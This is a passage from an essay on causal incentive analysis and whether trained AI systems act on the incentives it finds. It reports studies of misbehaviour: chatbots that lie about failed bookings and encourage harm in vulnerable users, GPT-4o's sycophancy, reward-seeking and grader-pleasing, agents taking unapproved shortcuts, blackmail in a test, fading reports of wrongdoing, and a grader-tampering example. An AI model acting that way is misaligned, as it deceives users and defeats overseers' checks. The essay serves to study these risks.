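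Splitting "what the person thinks" into separate nodes, such as beliefs about the summary, mood and trust in the model, can help the analysis, but someone still has to specify which of these the model may influence, and how. A system that warns drivers of an imminent crash is meant to change their behaviour. Most people would also accept a health chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit by explaining the risks, but not one that does it by inventing a diagnosis, even though the two chatbots could have identical diagrams.

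Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert, for example through a person's biases and emotions. A commenter on the post objected that almost anything appeals to somebody's biases, so what counts as covert depends on social norms. The objection seems right, so the analyst needs a standard from outside the diagram to judge what is covert.

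A standard for how a system may affect users' preferences also has to allow for ordinary change. If a developer penalises a system for changes in users' preferences, the system gains by stopping users from developing new interests. Ward and colleagues therefore distinguish a system that tries not to influence preferences from one that doesn't try to influence them. The second may still change preferences as a side effect.

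### A hidden incentive to change the users

A learner may fail to act on an incentive until someone changes how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, with recommenders in mind. A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. The second is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, their name for a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would act on it given enough training.

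One way to hide such an incentive is to make the learner myopic, so that it tries to increase only the current step's reward. Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they called unit tests, to check whether this works. In one, the learner repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
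|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward in the current step but reduces the next step's reward by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, as a recommender would if it showed unpopular posts today to make users more predictable tomorrow.

In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, that guess is less accurate, but the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A myopic learner should guess zero for both.

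Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners were still myopic and their reward rule was unchanged, but large populations often failed the tests. Learners that happened to invest in the future scored better in the outer loop's comparisons, so it copied them.

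A myopic learner can also fail without an outer loop. In the first test, a simple Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its last choice, so cooperation usually earned 0 and defection usually earned −0.5. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating relative to defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in a topic after seeing an article about it, and came back more often if the recommended articles interested them. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Part of the extra change came from their higher accuracy. At equal accuracy, the outer loop increased the change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers had built the change in interests into the simulation, so the results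 show how an outer loop can amplify it, but not how easily real readers' interests change.

They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own investments. This largely worked in the unit tests but not in the recommender simulation.

An analyst could have flagged users' interests from a diagram of the recommender, but predicting whether the learner would act on the incentive required a second diagram showing the process that selected among learners. Such processes are common. For example, a company that tries several versions of a model on its users and keeps the one they like best is also running an outer loop, even if it never trains the model on users' reactions.

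### A recommender that polarised its users

The recommender diagram in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper includes users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that engineers usually leave these opinions out when they describe the problem to a learning algorithm. The description contains a state (a record of how users responded to recent recommendations), an action (the next recommendation), and a reward for clicks. If an analyst turns this description directly into a diagram, every path from recommendation to reward runs through the record of clicks. The designers want the system to influence that record, so the analyst sees nothing wrong.

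Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics, so something outside the record must affect clicks. Once the analyst adds a node for users' hidden interests, with an arrow from recommendations because reading recommended articles can change those interests, the criterion flags that node.

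The paper calls the resulting problem user tampering and distinguishes two stages. Tampering is "learnable" if the system has an incentive to tamper, meaning that it can raise its reward by changing users' interests. The system "exploits" tampering if this shows in its behaviour, meaning that in at least one situation it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on interests.

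Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that partisan users who see posts from the other side become more likely to click on posts from their own, an effect that some research on social media supports. To see whether a system would exploit this effect, they trained a Q-learner to make 30 recommendations to each simulated user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom this tactic didn't affect, posts that matched their existing tastes.

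A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then chose whichever source had done best so far, earned about as much reward. Yet the Q-learner learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. A developer therefore can't assume that a system will leave users alone just because a more innocent policy would do nearly as well.

An analyst could have foreseen the incentive once the diagram included users' interests. The strategy was much harder to foresee, because it also required knowing that opposing views can polarise people. The simulation has too few users and too simple a model of opinion to show how often real recommenders use this strategy.

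### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot has many more ways to influence someone than a recommender does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose four settings where they expected trouble: therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

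Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the first therapy experiment, every simulated user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. This was unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of users behaving this way. The model learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves and encouraged harmful habits only in them.

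Some invented numbers show how an analyst could miss this. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 0.3 to 0.9 for 2% of users, and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 for everyone else. If the model treats all users alike, encouragement changes the average approval rate by

$$0.02 \times 0.6 - 0.98 \times 0.7 = -0.674.$$

An analyst who pictures one typical user would therefore see no incentive for the model to encourage the habit. But if the model can tell users apart, it can encourage the habit in only the 2% and raise average approval by 0.012. Approval triples in those conversations, but the change in the average is too small for a developer to notice. To find the incentive, the analyst has to include differences between users and an arrow from the signs of those differences to the model's decision.

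Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them. The filter had blocked one way of winning approval but left another, as repairs to coding environments often did. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop harmful advice in the therapy chats. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

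Because the users were simulated and the settings were hand-picked, these results can't show how common this behaviour would be in a real product. They also don't apply directly to paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that most raters share but can't target a particular rater.

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which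 had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The incentive was foreseeable. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Williams and colleagues had published their results five months earlier. But OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, while a small trial with real users suggested that they liked it, and OpenAI relied on the trial. The trial was a poor check because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model had learned to please them. It was also an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues described, because it favoured the more pleasing version.

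The size of the problem would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on how several reward signals combined, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. A diagram would have shown a path from flattery through the user to the reward both before and after the update. Timing probably mattered too. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

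### Other agents change their policies too

In an ordinary causal influence diagram, everything except the agent's decision follows a fixed rule. A fixed rule poorly describes another agent that learns or reasons about what the first one will do. For example, if a coding agent starts hiding its mistakes, the developer may train a reviewing agent to look harder, and the coding agent's old policy may stop working.

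Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to cover several agents in 2003. Fox (2024) explains in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* that a multi-agent influence diagram starts with a fixed list of agents and assigns every decision and utility node to one of them. Analysts usually solve it by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

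*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops these diagrams into causal games, in which the arrows represent cause and effect. Each agent's policy has its own node, like the mechanism nodes Kenton and colleagues used. The arrows between these nodes can form a loop, because the agents' policies may depend on each other. The analyst must also state how the agents choose their policies, for example by assuming that each plays its best response to the others.

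Fox illustrates the method with a firm that uses an automated system to hire workers. Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, but the system can see only whether someone went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, while university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

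| Who goes to university | Whom the system hires | Workers with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and any share of graduates | 0% |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates and 80% of the others | 25% |
| Everyone | All graduates, and at most 60% of the others | 100% |

In the middle row, for example, a hard worker who goes to university gets a job and keeps 5 − 1 = 4. Not going gives an 80% chance of 5, which is also worth 4 on average, so hard workers do equally well either way. Lazy workers would keep only 3 after university, so they don't go.

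Even the instrumental control incentive depends on which equilibrium the agents reach, although the arrows and payoffs stay the same. Suppose that nobody goes to university and the system would hire workers with or without a degree. Going to university then wouldn't change whether a worker gets a job, so the worker has no instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision. If everyone goes and the system rejects anyone without a degree, the worker does have that incentive.

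The path criterion can still rule out an incentive whatever policies the other agents follow, because the analyst can treat each of their decisions as an ordinary node. Carey treated an agent's own decisions at other steps the same way.

An agent may still influence others through the policy nodes. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses causal games to represent commitment, in which an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. For example, a known commitment to retaliate can change how others behave even if the agent never has to carry it out. If developers train several agents together over many rounds, one agent's current policy can shape what the others learn. An analyst who models only one round would miss this effect.

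### Why several equilibria make prediction harder

When a game has several equilibria, an analyst can use a causal game to answer a question for all of them at once, such as whether a change would benefit an agent. If the answer is the same in every equilibrium, the analyst doesn't need to know which one the agents will reach.

Hammond and colleagues analysed a simplified model of the UK home insurance market. A regulator had proposed banning different prices for new and existing customers, expecting customers to be better off on average. In the model, two insurers charged new customers £206 and renewing customers £244 before the ban. After it, one insurer charged everyone £288 and the other £250. Many customers rarely switched, so the insurers earned more by raising prices for them than by competing for the rest. The average customer's net benefit fell from £52 to about £23 in every equilibrium.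 An analyst who held the insurers' pricing policies fixed would have missed this effect.

The share of customers who would switch insurer differed between equilibria. Before the ban, it was 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on what customers did when switching and staying were equally good for them. After the ban, it was 0% or 43.2%. Hammond and colleagues gave every equilibrium the same weight and calculated that switching would fall from 36% to 21.6%. But the model provides no reason to think that the equilibria are equally likely, and switching would rise if the market began in the 0% equilibrium and ended in the 43.2% one.

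Trained language models can also move between equilibria while the game stays the same. Zarov and colleagues had groups of eight agents play a stag hunt at different points in Avalon-M1-Mini's training. Hunting hare guaranteed a modest reward, while hunting stag gave a larger one only if at least six agents chose it. The game has one equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag and another in which everyone hunts hare. During training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the agents' reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward. A diagram of the game would have looked the same at every point, so it couldn't have predicted the change.

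Changing the rules of a game can make agents' behaviour more predictable. In one game, agents could contribute to a shared fund. Their average contributions ranged from 31% to 81% of what they had, depending on the stage of training. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training. For a designer who controls the rules, adding enforcement may therefore be more useful than trying to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach.

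### Agents that add to the diagram

A multi-agent influence diagram needs a complete list of agents and variables from the start, but some agents can add to that list. Avalon-M1-Mini's CEO agent decides how many specialists to hire, writes their job descriptions, chooses which tools each one gets and can fire them at any time. Each specialist makes its own decisions, so the CEO's hiring decisions determine which other decisions will exist.

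When the environment limits the number of agents, an analyst can draw all of them in advance. If the CEO can hire at most eight specialists, the diagram needs nine agents and a yes/no variable for each specialist showing whether it has been hired. It also needs 72 one-way links between the agents, because any agent can message any other. The criterion would then flag nearly everything the specialists do, which is correct but unhelpful, since the CEO hires them to affect the result.

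Checking tools is more useful. A specialist may start without a shell or web access and receive it later, so the analyst should assume that every specialist has every tool the CEO can grant. If this creates a path to something no agent should touch, such as the grader, the designer can remove the tool from the CEO's list.

Even when the designer fixes the number of agents, training can change how they organise themselves. In Avalon-M1-Mini's software-building tasks, lead roles grew from about 1% to 11% of hires during training, and the leads became the main source of information for their teams. Nobody had designed this hierarchy, and although an analyst could have mapped the possible links between agents before training, they could not have predicted which ones the agents would come to rely on.

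On the open internet, the causal diagram may have no boundary. An agent with a browser can open accounts, rent computers or start programs that keep running after it stops. Other agents may then use them, as happened with the accounts in AISI's hacking tests. Each account, computer or program could be a new node in the diagram. Fox lists settings that change over time among the extensions that causal games still need.

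Even a coarse node, such as "number of agents working on the task", can show why an agent might want to add other agents. Avalon-M1-Mini scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs with eight specialists, compared with 23.8% alone. A diagram of this system would have a path from the CEO's decisions through that node to the score. Zarov and colleagues warn that, in more capable systems, such gains may create an incentive to seize resources. The analyst can find this incentive without listing any of the agents, and the designer can respond by limiting their number, as the Avalon software does. The incentive varies by task, since extra agents didn't help on coding benchmarks.

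### Reporting to humans under a shared reward

Zarov and colleagues trained every agent in an Avalon organisation on the organisation's total reward, without estimating how much each agent had contributed. They tested whether the agents would refuse to take part in wrongdoing and whether they would report it to a human. They ran each of three invented scenarios 30 times at ten points in training. They modelled the cyberattack scenario on the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

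| Scenario | Refused to take part | Reported it at step 50 | Reported it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | Every agent | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Joining a cyberattack | Every agent | 77% of runs | 20% of runs at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |
| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

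Refusal remained almost universal, but reporting declined persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the safety-report scenario, reporting fell and then recovered, and the difference between the first and last tests was not statistically significant.

The agents mostly still noticed the problem. In the takeover scenario, 88–98% of them considered using the override that would remove the committee's control, but none used it. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting the people running the evaluation in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200. The last three points for the cyberattack scenario are harder to compare with the others because the agents urging the attack ran on the version of the model under test, whereas they had previously run on a fixed version.

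Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation, though they note that their experiments do not isolate this cause. In incentive analysis, the agents had no incentive to report because reporting had no path to the reward. But this doesn't by itself explain a decline, since a habit that doesn't affect the reward could persist. Training also put the agents under time pressure, which may have discouraged anything that didn't help with the task.

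The shared reward may not be responsible for the drop in reporting. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or gave them other options. To test this, someone could train one copy of the model on the same tasks with individual rewards, and another with a reward for justified reports. If reporting fell as far under individual rewards, the shared reward would be an unlikely cause. If only the copy rewarded for justified reports kept up its reporting, that would support the explanation Zarov and colleagues propose.

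## Do trained systems follow the incentives that the analysis finds?

Trained systems follow some of the incentives in an accurate diagram but not others. They also do harmful things that no incentive in the diagram explains. The path criterion concerns what an optimal policy would gain, but training starts from a model with existing tendencies and reinforces whatever earned reward in its rollouts.

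### An incentive that training never reinforces

Training can only reinforce what a system does. Suppose a coding agent could get a perfect score by finding a password, logging in to the grading server and changing its score there. If the agent takes each of these three steps once in a hundred opportunities, it will complete the sequence about once in a million rollouts. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, there is a 90% chance that this never happens. The first two steps earn nothing by themselves, so training doesn't make the agent more likely to complete the sequence.

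The diagram is the same for a more capable model, but that model might take each step one time in ten. It would then complete the sequence about 100 times in the same run, and training would make the sequence more common.

A model's initial behaviour also affects what it learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a behaviour that is already common appears in more rollouts, so training has more chances to reinforce it. That behaviour may crowd out a rarer one that would have received more reward.

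### Harm that comes from somewhere else

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Another model, called the teacher, often writes those answers.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through only this stage and found that it was willing to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They traced the behaviour largely to the teacher that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the blackmail, while deleting the same prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the data transferred the behaviour.

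A causal influence diagram of a later reinforcement learning stage would have no arrow for any of this. An analyst could correctly find that blackmail earns no reward in that stage, but the model might already have the habit when the stage begins.

### Does reward become the system's goal?

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner (2022) argued that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it. A cleaning robot that earns reward for collecting rubbish may end up with a rule such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera image, grab it". Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes this example from a later theory in which many such patterns gain or lose influence during training. The robot collects rubbish reliably, but nothing in it represents reward. If someone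 placed a reward-increasing button beside it, the robot would have an incentive to press the button but might not do so.

The reply is that stronger optimisation brings behaviour closer to what the reward favours. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards strategies that earn reward, whether or not they resemble any human character. Its main evidence is that, with enough optimisation, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read. It accepts that weak reinforcement learning may only make some of the model's existing characters more prominent.

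These positions are compatible, since Turner's argument shows that a system needn't pursue reward, while the reply concerns what happens as training gets longer and the model more capable. Incentive analysis depends heavily on which of them describes a given system. A system made of habits will exploit the channels it used in training, but one that works out what would earn reward, which researchers call a reward-seeker, may also exploit a channel it has never used.

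Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing program that spun its boat in circles to collect points. The program was hacking its reward but had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it considers faking its test results but does honest work because it decides that the grader would probably notice.

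### One training run at four stages

Whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeker, which aims to please its grader, behaves the same as a model that aims to do what its developer wants, so observing a model's ordinary work won't show which kind it is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

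They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy used single quotation marks:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

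Here $R$ is the share of rollouts with some feature $f$, $G_f$ means the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other authority prefers its opposite. A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

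The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other.

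The researchers also tested the model's honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

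The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before the extra training. It already behaved as if the grader would reward finishing.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled more of them, and found that neither explained the rise. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it did badly on the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. The evidence for a rise was also mixed in two of the four main evaluations of o3.

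The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, nevertheless writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The o3 and Olmo results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

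The late checkpoint acted on false beliefs, which is the more awkward finding for an analyst. The documents changed the model's behaviour in the test even though the test stayed the same. An analyst would therefore need a diagram of what the model believes about its grader, as with the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on many environments partly to keep them from learning tricks that work in only one, but this variety may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog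 post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts very rare.

To see why, suppose each environment has its own trick, such as skipping the hard tests, and a model can also earn reward in any environment by reasoning about what the grader will reward. This general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick. The run has 1,000 rollouts, divided equally among the environments, and each rollout multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that environment by 1.01. The general strategy therefore gains weight in all 1,000 rollouts, while each trick gains weight only in the rollouts from its own environment.

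| Environments | Rollouts that strengthen each trick | Final weight of the general strategy relative to each trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 250 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.7 |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that if a model reasons about what the grader rewards in one environment, it becomes more likely to do so in all the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that the argument depends on this transfer, and adds that reasoning about reward might also spread because it helps a model discover effective strategies faster.

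If the prediction is right, analysing environments one at a time can miss the main risk. A designer could examine each of the 147 environments Avalon-M1-Mini trained on, find a small and tolerable incentive in each, and still end up with a system that looks for whatever the grader rewards.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

An experiment can test whether incentives affect behaviour by making the same shortcut useful in some runs and useless in others. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten AI models and seven realistic office tasks. In one task, an agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It could reduce usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval.

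Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. That makes 210 runs per version and 1,680 in all. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful (baseline) | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, with a vague rule | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
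| Baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the honest route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The best evidence that incentives matter comes from comparing the two permitted versions. Both had the same rules, but agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Blocking the honest route had the largest effect, and telling the agents that the task was critical had no effect.

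The low rate of shortcut use in the baseline is weaker evidence that agents resist incentives than the result with the honest route blocked. In the baseline, the honest route was open and agents completed 98.9% of tasks, so the shortcut could hardly improve their chances. When the honest route was blocked, the shortcut was the only way to finish, yet agents did not use it in 173 of 210 runs.

Behaviour also varied widely between models facing identical tasks, even though an analyst would draw the same diagram for each model. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. When the honest route in the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

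A small follow-up with the Gemini models shows that other influences can outweigh an incentive. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the honest route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, although the shortcut remained just as useful.

The agents in this benchmark were already trained and received no further training on the tasks, so the results show how models respond to an incentive they meet for the first time. Training them over thousands of rollouts with a reward for completing the task could push the rates much higher, especially where the honest route never works.

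### Reward hacks that spread

An analysis can correctly identify an incentive without predicting everything that happens when a model follows it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on overt reward hacking also made it misbehave on prompts unlike those in its training. Højmark and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that such models learn to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

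Their own measurements fit this explanation. They compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. In short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

A diagram of the coding environment could have shown the incentive to tamper with its tests. But the misbehaviour elsewhere earned no reward in that environment, so no path in the diagram leads to it. Developers can reduce this wider misbehaviour through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still earns the same reward for the same action, so the diagram stays the same and the analysis can't predict the reduction.

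Meinke interprets the attack on Hugging Face in the same way. He argues that training surely never rewarded agents for breaking into that company, so they must have done it because they were pursuing a high score in general. That is plausible, but training had rewarded related habits, such as sending unauthorised messages to other agents. These habits may explain the attack as much as a general pursuit of reward does.

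### What must a capable agent know about its environment?

A system that acts on incentives it did not encounter in training presumably needs a causal model of its environment, as an analyst does. Two theorems show that certain kinds of competence require such a model.

The first result comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). Suppose an agent keeps making the best decision under a large set of interventions on its environment. For almost all environments, an observer who sees only these decisions can reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects the agent's utility, along with the probabilities, so the agent must contain this information.

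The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a website will be up or down. A faulty update takes the site down with probability 0.8, but the observer doesn't know this number. The observer tells the agent that someone will install the update with probability $p$ and will otherwise keep the site running. The site then goes down with probability $0.8p$, so the agent should switch its prediction to "down" when this passes one half, at $p = 0.625$. From the switching point, the observer calculates the unknown probability as $0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8$. If the update had no effect on the site, the agent would never switch.

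Agents that make slightly worse decisions still reveal an approximate model, though it may lack weak causal links. A more serious limitation here is that the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. In such tasks, no environmental variable lies between the decision and the utility, so the agent can't have an instrumental control incentive on any environmental variable.

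Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a second theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. Their agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. By offering it choices between two goals and watching which it pursues, an observer can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

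$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 0.07. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model of common events, even if nobody designed it to have one.

Under the same formula, an agent can be ignorant of rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of some result, the permitted error is about 0.5%, so the agent could be unaware that the result is possible. Many exploits depend on unusual conditions, so an agent can be competent at ordinary tasks without knowing about them. Richens and colleagues also proved that one can infer nothing useful about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

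The second theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules stay fixed and whose state the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the assumption of full observability. The internet and its users still don't fit the assumptions of a finite environment and fixed rules.

### When the agent knows a channel the designer missed

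Both theorems show that if an agent succeeds at goals that depend on a channel, its policy must contain information about that channel, whether or not the designer included it in the diagram. They do not show that the agent will have more information about its environment than its designer does. A language model may also have been trained on the manuals for the software in its sandbox, which its designer may not have read.

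If the agent's model contains a channel that the designer's model lacks, the difficulty of finding exploits protects the designer less. In the password example, an agent that understands how grading servers work can plan all three steps instead of trying each one by accident. The 90% chance that the exploit never appears was calculated for an agent that guesses.

Questioning an earlier model of the same kind, as Richens and colleagues describe, won't reveal the missing channel to the designer, because their method requires the designer to name the states that the goals refer to. A designer who has never thought of a package repository as a place for messages won't ask the model to choose between goals that involve leaving a message there. The method can estimate unknown probabilities of moving between listed states, but the designer has to supply the list.

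An agent's model can also contain channels that don't exist. The agent may then waste effort trying to use them, or behave well only because its model includes a monitor that isn't there. This good behaviour could disappear if the model were corrected, even if the environment and the reward stayed the same.

### What a verdict is worth as a prediction

Finding that a system has an incentive to do something is a poor guide to how often it will do it. In *Instrumental Choices*, the rate at which models took the same useful shortcut ranged from zero to about one in six. The finding is more informative when honest work can't earn the reward, the shortcut is easy for that model to find, and training will be long. It should also become more informative as models improve, because more capable models are more likely to find the shortcut.

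The analysis is better at predicting how a change to the environment will affect a behaviour than how often the behaviour will occur. Making a permitted shortcut useless cut its use from 17 runs to one, as the theory predicts. A designer choosing between two versions of an environment can therefore rely on the predicted direction of the difference more than on any estimate of the rate in either version.

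If the diagram is accurate, a finding of "no incentive" rules out reward as a reason for the system to influence a variable. The system may still influence it because of a habit from fine-tuning, a reward hack that carried over from another environment or a false belief about the grader. The developer has to train the system and measure its behaviour to find out how often that happens, preferably at several checkpoints, because the early o3 checkpoint's behaviour gave little indication of how the late one would behave.

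## Can objectives and environments be designed so that less has to be modelled?

To some extent, design can reduce how much has to be modelled. A designer who breaks every path to the reward that runs through people, for example, no longer has to list the ways the agent could influence them. Counterfactual oracles, path-specific objectives and MONA break paths by changing what earns reward, while restricted environments break them by limiting what the agent can reach. Each approach still relies on a coverage assumption, the premise that the designer's model contains every channel that matters to the conclusion, but that assumption has to cover less of the world.

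### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and found that it had an incentive to influence the world through its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a purely predictive "Scientist AI" and acknowledges the same problem, since the system is in effect free to choose when several answers would each come true if announced.

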